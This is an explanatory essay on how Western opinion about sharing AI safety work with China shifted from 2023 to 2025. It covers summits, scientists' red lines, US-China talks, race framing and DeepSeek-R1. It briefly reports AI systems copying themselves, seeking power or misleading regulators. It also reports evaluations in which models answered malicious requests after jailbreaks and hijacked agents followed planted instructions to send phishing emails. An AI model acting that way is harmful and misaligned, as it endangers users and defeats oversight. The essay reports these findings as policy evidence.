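# How Western opinion on sharing AI safety work with China shifted, 2023 to 2025

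## What sharing safety work meant, and why it had support in 2023 and 2024

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since 2023 people in Western countries have argued about whether to share AI safety work with China. Safety work means research, test methods, standards and incident reports intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, rather than to make them more capable. In the autumn of 2023, the British government invited Chinese officials to an international summit on AI safety, and prominent Western and Chinese scientists signed a joint statement asking for safety advances to be shared widely. By the end of 2025, many Western governments, companies and analysts treated China mainly as a rival to beat. This was a real change, but early support for sharing was more limited than the warm language of 2023 suggests. Western governments wanted to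 talk with China about safety, but very few people proposed handing over technical work.

### What there was to share, and how

Safety sharing means passing safety work to Chinese laboratories, researchers or officials. Some of this work is much more sensitive than the rest. Sharing published research raises little difficulty, since a laboratory in Beijing can already download it. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, vary in sensitivity. A general account of how to organise a testing team reveals little, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to the other side. Safety work also includes incident reports, which describe failures and misuse,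 and verification mechanisms, which are technical means of checking that another party is keeping an agreement about AI, for example through audit trails in software or special features on chips.

Safety work can be shared through open publication, joint research, Track II dialogues and talks between governments. Open publication requires no decision about China. Joint research is more common than the politics would suggest. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign collaborator of American researchers. Most American safety research still has no foreign co-author. Track II dialogues are meetings of scientists, former officials and other experts who do not speak for their governments. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between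 US and Chinese companies* reports that people from the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in this way in Geneva in July and October 2023, with the governments' knowledge. Talks between governments were the most limited channel in these years.

Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals separately and in parallel, from "collaboration", in which they pursue a goal jointly. Ministers who sign a declaration are coordinating, whereas the American and British safety institutes were collaborating when they tested a model together. The distinction helps in reading almost every document of the period, because a government can be enthusiastic about coordinating with China but unwilling to collaborate with it.

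"Western opinion" loosely refers to the views of governments, AI companies, researchers, policy analysts and the public, which may not change together. In October 2023, for example, Western and Chinese scientists met to draft a joint statement on safety in the same month that the US government tightened its controls on selling chips to China. Official texts and signed statements give a fair picture of what governments and scientists thought, but they are a poor guide to public opinion.

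### Four premises

The case for sharing, pieced together from the speeches and statements of the time, runs as follows:

1. Some serious risks from AI cross borders.
2. Chinese developers will build systems that can cause such harm.
3. Sharing safety work with China makes the harm less likely.
4. What the sharing country gains in safety outweighs what its rival gains in capability or advantage.

This argument is a reconstruction, since advocates usually asserted one or two of the steps and left the rest unsaid. The first two steps are enough to justify a meeting, because if a model from Shenzhen could cause harm in London, British officials have a reason to ask what its developers are doing about that, whatever they think of sharing any work. A case for transferring technical work needs all four steps. The third also assumes that the recipient wants the safety work and will use it. The fourth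 is a comparison, and whether it holds can depend on the item being shared, because some safety techniques also make a model more useful.

The standard precedent comes from the Cold War. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. All four steps held for that item at that time, because both sides plainly benefited from avoiding an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), researchers at the think tank RAND concluded from the same case that America may wish to keep its competitors safer for its own benefit, but that it may be safer to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting and leave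 technical matters alone.

### The invitation to Bletchley

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the invitation to China was its most disputed feature. The government justified the invitation with the first two premises, almost word for word. According to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly said Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the technology's leading nations. Rishi Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said at the Royal Society that AI "does not respect borders" and that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

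Sunak's party was divided over the invitation. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, reported that Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask for it to be withdrawn. Truss argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement. But Bob Seeley, a Conservative MP who had pressed for a harder line on Beijing, thought the invitation was broadly good news. Seeley accepted that China might learn what others were doing and then go its own way, but thought it wrong to exclude China before talks had started.

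Truss objected that China would not keep its word. She did not deny that AI risks cross borders or that China could build dangerous systems. Her objection is a much stronger argument against relying on an agreement than against holding a discussion. Sunak did not really answer it, and at this summit he hardly needed to, because the resulting text contained few commitments that anyone could break.

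Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and "best addressed through international cooperation", and were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would develop its own risk-based policies, collaborating "as appropriate" and recognising that national approaches might differ. They would also support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of frontier models, which were then the most capable general-purpose systems, and meet again in 2024.

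The declaration contains the first premise in full. China's signature, alongside language about the special responsibility of frontier developers, implies the second. Signatories endorsed the third only in the general sense that cooperation and shared evidence help, and they did not address the fourth. No signatory committed to sharing tests, methods or results with anyone. The most concrete joint product was a report. All the countries present agreed to support an international "State of the Science" review of frontier AI's capabilities and risks, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a statement from the British chair. Such a review shares knowledge with China, but through open publication.

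The technical part of the summit took place on the second day, without China. In the chair's statement *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The governments planned shared methodologies, staff secondments and joint research. They also planned to share evaluation results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model was going into use. In the terms of Bucknall and colleagues, China took part in the coordination at Bletchley, but the allies collaborated only among themselves. Sunak was open about this in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where he said that those who had opposed inviting China were wrong and, a few sentences later, described the testing pact as the work of "like-minded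 governments".

In his October speech, Sunak had gone further than the declaration by promising that Britain would make the work of its new AI Safety Institute "available to the world". Taken literally, that includes Chinese laboratories, although the government could still choose which findings to publish.

### What the scientists asked for

Researchers endorsed sharing more readily than governments did, mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the meeting's statement. The nineteen signatories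 called AI safety "a global public good" that deserved public and private money, "with advances in safety shared widely". No government text from 2023 or 2024 supports sharing as explicitly.

Their specific requests, though, were mostly for measures each country could take at home without sharing any work with China. They wanted mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold, independent audits of frontier developers, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed set red lines, along with all its copies. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

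The second dialogue met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the IDAIS participants filled in the red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
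- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

They repeated the one-third request, proposed that countries make market access conditional on meeting global standards, and this time asked directly for joint research, through visiting researcher programmes and in-depth safety conferences and workshops. On the second day the scientists met senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. Still, a Track II meeting had put a specific proposal before government officials.

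Venice followed in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), again from the organisers, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yao among the scientists, alongside governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua. In the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) they made three proposals:

- Emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would register models, report incidents and draw up contingency plans together.
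- A safety assurance framework, under which a developer would have to make a high-confidence case that a sufficiently capable model is safe before deploying it.
- Global funds for independent research on safety and verification, including methods that would let one state check another's claims while protecting confidential information.

The statement thus explicitly added incident reports and verification mechanisms to the programme. In the most ambitious sentence of the series, its signatories also called on states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from geostrategic competition over capabilities.

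That sentence presupposes separability, the claim that some safety work can be shared without making the recipient's AI significantly more capable. The fourth premise depends on this claim, but the Venice signatories did not argue for it when they made their request to governments. A few months earlier, Guest and Williams (2024), analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had considered the issue more carefully in *Topics for track IIs*. They sorted possible topics by the chance that discussing them would spread dangerous capabilities or reveal how advanced a country's systems were. They judged the risk low for lessons about running audits and red teams, for agreement on red lines, and for a short list of technical methods such as detecting when a system behaves anomalously. Their cautionary example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a well-known training technique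 that makes a model easier to steer and therefore more useful to its owner. They supported exchange with China topic by topic, which is a narrower position than "shared widely".

### The government talks

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety "through U.S.-China government talks". Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this "a modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer. According to the readout, Biden also promised to keep preventing the use of advanced American technology against American security.

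The US government endorsed dialogue with China at the Geneva talks on 14 May 2024 but ruled out technology transfer. Before the talks, American officials told reporters to expect no joint statement or other "deliverables", as Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported. CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* quoted one official as saying that the talks were "not focused on promoting any form of technical collaboration" and reported that technology protection policies were not up for negotiation.

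Afterwards both sides called the exchange constructive. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said that the two delegations had compared their approaches to AI safety and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry protested against American "restrictions and pressure", according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China*. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) judged that the meeting had failed to deliver meaningful progress because Washington had sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing had sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

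The leaders' next meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, produced a more definite result. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi agreed on the importance of keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In May, Paul Scharre of the Center for New American Security had called this "a low bar to clear" in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. The United States had made such a pledge in 2022, and China's military had not. Later writers sometimes overstate what was agreed in Lima. Bucknall and colleagues describe an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, and Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, describe one to limit it. The readout covers only the decision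 to use the weapons, not the rest of the command system. The agreement was still a real convergence on a catastrophic risk, and it did not require either side to disclose anything to the other.

### Where the cooperation stopped

Meanwhile, Washington was working to slow China's progress in AI. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced tighter export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. The release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), describes a new limit on "performance density", which the bureau added to prevent workarounds of the older threshold, and a licence requirement that covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Officials saw no contradiction between the controls and the talks. Both served their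 aims, which were to compete with China on AI capability and to keep discussing the risk of disaster with it.

Meanwhile, the sharing of technical safety work developed among allies. A week after Geneva, leaders meeting in Seoul issued a statement on cooperation in AI safety science (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). It came from the same ten countries and the European Union that had agreed the testing pact at Bletchley. On 21 November 2024, five days after the Lima meeting, safety institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a standing body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. In their mission statement, the members planned to share research results, run joint tests and exchange findings from domestic evaluations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The founding members included Kenya but not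 China. They said they would engage partners "in all regions of the world" but did not invite any in particular.

By the end of 2024, allied governments were building channels to share evaluation methods and results with each other. The channels with China were summit declarations, one round of official talks, a growing number of Track II meetings, and whatever anyone chose to publish.

### The charge that Beijing would sell its cooperation

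Some critics thought even this was too much. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, set out the objection in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete* in March 2024. They conceded that the public-goods argument is "compelling" in general, but argued that it fails when one party acts in bad faith. They predicted that Beijing would trade "its purported cooperation on AI safety" for looser restrictions on American technology and data. They also predicted that it would sign agreements that bound the United States, break them, and then ask for further concessions in return for complying.

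Their evidence was a list of precedents. In 2006 China agreed to build its nuclear programme around a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. Over the following decade, entities with ties to the Chinese government stole the company's technical data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They also cited China's new coal plants despite its climate pledges, its record on North Korean sanctions, and its withholding of information early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They asserted that the virus probably came from a laboratory with American funding, a claim that remains in dispute. They concluded that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed".

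The prediction about what Beijing would want was correct. Two months later, the Chinese delegation arrived in Geneva hoping to get the export controls lifted, but Washington refused. The official who briefed reporters had said before the meeting that the controls were not up for negotiation. Singer, who favours renewed talks, writes that the United States rejected "chips for safety" in 2024 and should reject it again. The prediction is therefore a stronger argument against that bargain than against meeting at all, provided that the United States can refuse the bargain.

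The Westinghouse case is also weaker than it looks, because China obtained the design of a commercial reactor, which is what it wanted to build. A format for reporting incidents, or advice on organising an outside audit, is much more like the permissive action link, and Guest and Williams drew up their list of topics to keep discussion to items of that kind. The Bletchley signatories had made very few commitments that China could gain from breaking. A more demanding agreement would need verification, and the critics have a point here, because the scientists at Venice were still asking for money to develop the methods.

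These replies leave two worries unanswered. Guest and Williams acknowledge in a footnote that American policymakers complain of having to make concessions just to get China to take part in talks, and that a reader could accept their whole analysis and remain sceptical for that reason. They also exclude from their analysis the risk that attending a dialogue exposes participants to espionage. Both worries are minor objections to publishing papers but stronger objections to visiting researchers and joint projects, where people work inside each other's institutions. The Beijing statement had asked for this form of sharing, but no Western government had offered it.

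## How race framing gained ground, and what DeepSeek-R1 changed

The critics at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies objected to sharing because they did not trust Beijing. During 2024 a different objection, race framing, spread through Washington and the AI companies. Race framing treats AI as a contest that one country will win, so whatever helps the rival is a loss. This objection would apply even if Beijing kept every promise. By the end of 2025 American officials routinely spoke of Chinese AI in this way, although their language changed much more than the flow of safety work did.

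### What race framing claims

Race framing rests on three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will decide the military and economic outcome.
2. Its lead will last.
3. Any help to the rival is therefore a loss.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, stated the first two most fully in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that came out on 4 June 2024, according to Lawfare. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner "a decisive military advantage". He compares this to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He argues that automated researchers could compress decades of weapons development into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive.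 Nuclear weapons might not protect the country that fell behind, because better sensors and swarms of small drones could find and disable its submarines and launchers. If AI systems began to improve AI very quickly, he thinks a lead of months could be enough.

Experts dispute the first premise. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents differing views on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at every cognitive task, would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. If it mainly spreads them, being first matters much less, and the United States and China face a common threat from everyone else who obtains the technology.

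The third premise does not follow from the other two. Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because it gives a country time to work on safety. A country that was two years ahead, rather than two months, could stop for six months to check its systems. He calls an early safety treaty "fanciful", since either side could secretly break out of it, and would offer China a deal only once America was clearly winning. That argument is about treaties. Sharing a technique that kept a Chinese system under its developers' control, without making it more powerful, would reduce a danger that Aschenbrenner takes seriously and would not shrink America's lead. A believer in the race can reject sharing it only by saying that no such technique exists, which means denying separability.

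Ordinary competition with China does not require anyone to reject sharing AI safety work with it. Airlines compete for passengers and still exchange information about accidents. Export controls are also compatible with sharing, and the Biden administration kept them in place throughout the Geneva talks. Distrust of Beijing is a reason to choose safety work whose value does not depend on the recipient's honesty. The United States distrusted the Soviet Union when it shared the design of permissive action links. A fair test of whether a statement from this period rejects sharing is therefore whether its author would withhold work that made an accident in China less likely without making Chinese models more capable. Hardly anyone addressed that question directly, and many had probably not considered it.

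### The turn began before R1

The tone of Western debate had been changing for at least half a year when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Donald Trump took office on the same day, so we cannot tell from timing alone which of the two events changed the tone in the weeks that followed.

Competitive language is older still. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* (2021) describes a mission from Congress to maintain America's "advantage in artificial intelligence". In 2024, heads of AI companies began to speak this way too, and as if the result would be final. In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post that the world would get either a democratic or an authoritarian AI and that there was "no third option", according to Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024). Altman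 wanted better protection against theft, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and investment, and new global norms. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), Altman said the democratic world had to "win". Yet the same article suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so Altman had adopted the first premise without clearly adopting the third.

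In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, until its rivals found it better to stop competing. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars*, called this a "suicide race". Tegmark argued that an entente would almost certainly lead China to race too, and that both countries would lose if either finished, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He wanted each country to adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest. Their regulators could then compare notes, as they do on drugs and aircraft. The disagreement depends on whether developers will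 solve the control problem in time. If they do not, the premise that the leading country will decide the outcome is false.

The most official statement of the race framing came on 19 November 2024, three days after Biden and Xi met in Lima. The main recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies and a top defence priority rating for their supplies. The commission only advises Congress, but all twelve members voted for the report. Its text was current as of 11 October, more than three months before R1, which later helped the commissioners' case. When the commission pressed the idea again in February 2025, Axios (2025) described a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China".

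### How close China was

DeepSeek had attracted attention a month earlier, in December 2024, when it reported training a model at the level of GPT-4 for only $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). That figure and R1's low price sent technology shares down. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost about 17 per cent.

The figure covers the training of DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, but not the company's wider research costs. R1 added a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems such as mathematics and coding and learns to reason through them at length. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* estimated how far the two models departed from existing trends. Its author, Amodei, runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for a policy, but he showed his arithmetic. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was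 falling about fourfold a year, so a Chinese model as good as the American models of a year earlier should have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he treated as a further factor of about two in training cost, so a model that cost an eighth as much would have been on trend. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older at a lower cost, but that the saving was far smaller than the headlines claimed.

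Amodei also thought R1 was less impressive than V3. He argued that companies had only just begun scaling up reinforcement learning, so for a short time several of them could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. What he considered new was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate an expected fall in cost.

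This affected the argument for sharing safety work in two opposite ways. It strengthened the argument by making it much harder to doubt that Chinese developers would build systems capable of causing harm. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so people in any country could run it. But it weakened the argument because mistakes in sharing matter more when a rival is close. A safety technique that happens to speed up Chinese developers by two months matters little if China is five years behind, but it removes a quarter of the lead if China is eight months behind.

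### Tighter controls or a truce

Amodei concluded that chip controls had become more important. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and America would have such AI, and China might direct more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise, America and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time, and might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI. He argued that smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but were unlikely to move a million.

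Two academics, Goldstein and Salib (2025), drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They accept that the best Chinese model was probably still a generation behind, but argue that if the gap has closed, both countries have less reason to race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, and whose opponent is at mile zero, may reasonably run, but two runners side by side at the start should agree to cancel the race.

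Let *p* be a country's chance of winning the race, *W* its gain from dominating the other, and *L* its loss from being dominated, both measured against a truce. Racing is worth *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*, so it beats a truce only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*W* + *L*). If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 75 per cent. At parity, with *p* at one half, it should race only if the gain exceeds the loss, and a country that dislikes risk should require an even larger gain.

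Goldstein and Salib respond to the objection that an AI race has no finish line and that each further step ahead may be worth more than the last. They argue that this favours racing for a country already well ahead, but that when two countries are nearly tied, the first steps gain little and the opponent can match them. Aschenbrenner disagrees, arguing that a few months could be decisive at the critical time.

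The truce argument works only if a truce is possible. Goldstein and Salib say that if the only options are winning and losing, a country should "run like mad", and that this is more urgent when the two sides are level. The argument therefore depends on whether each side can verify what the other is doing. They point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear forces, although its checks broke down during the war in Ukraine. They also expect the most capable models to need large, conspicuous facilities, since a company that can do much with few chips could do more with many. That is plausible, but it is weak grounds for trusting a rival when survival is at stake.

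Amodei's conclusion assumes that China would accept falling permanently behind. Goldstein and Salib warn that merely expecting an American leap could lead Beijing to prefer war now to war later, a risk Amodei's essay does not address.

Neither essay discusses safety work. Amodei wants to withhold chips and does not mention test methods or incident reports. Goldstein and Salib want a joint laboratory with equal control and two chief executives, one American and one Chinese, which would give China the most capable models themselves. The scientists at Venice had not asked for anything like that. A government could accept all of Amodei's essay and still exchange incident reports with Beijing, even without a truce.

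### What governments changed in 2025

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give their safety test results to the US government. This left the government with less safety information but did not close any channel to China. R1 cannot have been the cause, because Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform in July 2024.

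At the Paris summit in February 2025, the successor to Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China and about sixty others signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In the terms of Bucknall and colleagues, both countries withdrew from an instance of coordination. The practical loss was small, because the statement barely covered catastrophic risk and committed nobody to sharing technical work. Still, all three governments had signed the same statement at Bletchley in 2023.

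Only one of the year's prominent proposals would have directly restricted safety sharing. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January, nine days after R1, and his office presented it as a response to DeepSeek. The bill would have barred Americans from intentionally conducting AI research "in collaboration with" a Chinese university, laboratory or company, or transferring information relating to AI research directly to China. Penalties included fines of up to $100 million for companies and $1 million for individuals, as well as five years without federal funding. The bill defines research as systematic study directed toward fuller scientific knowledge, which on its face includes a joint paper on how to test a model for dangerous behaviour. The visiting researchers that the Beijing dialogue had asked for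 would have been in serious legal danger. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, also appealed to American advantage, objecting that the bill risked "hurting U.S. technical dominance". AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as proposed, and Congress did not pass it in 2025.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names reflected a narrower idea of safety and, in the American case, a stronger concern with competition. China lost nothing from the changes, because neither institute had been sharing unpublished work with Chinese laboratories. The allies continued to collaborate. NIST, the standards agency that houses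 CAISI, lists a joint exercise by the two renamed institutes and a publication by their international network, which has replaced "safety" in its own name with "Measurement, Evaluation, and Science".

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. It directed officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules, which made coordination harder. It also supported research on making AI systems controllable and robust, and directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

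CAISI did so on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The results on security were worse for DeepSeek:

| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
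|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safeguards | 94% | 8% |
| Likelihood that an agent follows planted malicious instructions | 12 times the American rate | baseline |
| Inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives repeated | 4 times the American rate | baseline |

The first two rows are for R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

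Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and proof that American AI "dominates". CAISI's political brief means it is not a neutral judge, but the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too wide for bias to explain much of it. The same numbers are also good evidence for sharing, because they show that DeepSeek had a great deal to learn about safeguards while its models were spreading quickly around the world. By publishing the findings, CAISI made them available to DeepSeek's engineers, so the evaluation was itself a small act of safety sharing.

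The larger loss in 2025 was that the official talks begun in Geneva did not resume, though no law prevented them. The administration did not apply race framing consistently either. During the summer it cleared the way for Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip that Amodei wanted to ban, and in December Trump said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Officials argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, so the administration did not believe that all help to a rival is a loss.

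### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's public position changed more than Washington's. In June 2023 Altman told a Beijing conference by video that China had some of the world's best AI talent and that he hoped its researchers would contribute to making advanced AI safe. The Washington Post article followed in July 2024. That month OpenAI also began blocking access to its API from China, where it had never officially offered its services. In March 2025 the company's submission to the White House on the Action Plan described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and suggested that allied countries ban Chinese models that endanger privacy or security. OpenAI had a commercial interest in such a ban, since DeepSeek was giving away a rival product.

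Anthropic's public position changed less. Its staff had joined the unofficial Geneva meetings of 2023, but Amodei's 2024 and 2025 essays are consistent with each other, and in its March 2025 submission the company again asked for tighter chip controls and for a government able to test foreign and American models for security risks. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), Amodei had also discussed how DeepSeek's model would generate information about bioweapons. That is a danger to people outside China as well, and chip controls do nothing about a model that anyone can already download.

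In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China. Like OpenAI's block, this restricts products, so Chinese laboratories can still read the safety research that both companies publish. But their researchers have lost an easy legal way to test the American models themselves.

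## Whether safety work can be shared without strengthening a rival

Someone who sees AI as a race against China can still want Chinese AI to be safe, as long as making it safer does not also help China catch up. Much of the 2025 argument about sharing was therefore about whether safety work could be separated from work that makes AI more capable. The scientists at Venice had assumed that it could. On 30 January 2025, ten days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, RAND published a detailed case for doubting this. Its researchers supported talks with China, so their doubts are hard to dismiss as a pretext for refusing them.

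### Seatbelts and brakes

Some safety techniques improve capability directly. RAND pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model easier to steer, can instil Communist Party ideology as well as American values such as freedom and equality. A rival can also repurpose a safety tool, for example by using a test of how well a model helps with offensive cyber operations to train a model to be better at them.

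Basic research can also improve capabilities, in ways that are harder to predict. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is meant to provide evidence that a system is safe, but in a few cases its discoveries have inspired changes to the basic design of models that make them more efficient. These changes make systems cheaper without making them safer. That helps developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are because of American export controls.

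RAND also worried that, even if nothing leaked, sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive "faster and more dangerously". People trust a more controllable system with more important jobs, including military ones. China might become a stronger competitor, or it might put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into weapons, where a failure could start a crisis.

Simple arithmetic shows when this effect outweighs the benefit. Suppose a country uses its AI systems *n* times a year and each use has a probability *p* of causing a serious accident, so it can expect *np* accidents. If a shared technique cuts *p* by a fraction *r*, accidents increase only if use grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *r*). For example, if the technique halves the accident rate, use must more than double. This assumes that accidents stay equally bad, but they would be worse if China moved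 its systems from customer service to missile defence.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) replied that a small gain in a rival's capability can be worth accepting. In Sheehan's example, if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If "25 per cent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents per use, use would have to grow by a third to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely to result from a 2 per cent gain in capability. But Sheehan's figures are hypothetical, and RAND's concern is that people would trust the model more, which could happen without any gain in capability.

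RAND saw some truth in the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argued that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress became much faster. However, withholding a technique also leaves Chinese systems without the safeguard during those months.

### What the nuclear locks show

Both sides of the argument cite the permissive action links that the United States described to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Knight and Singer (2026), in the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, treat that disclosure as a precedent for sharing. They argue that even intense rivals can cooperate if they are careful about what they disclose.

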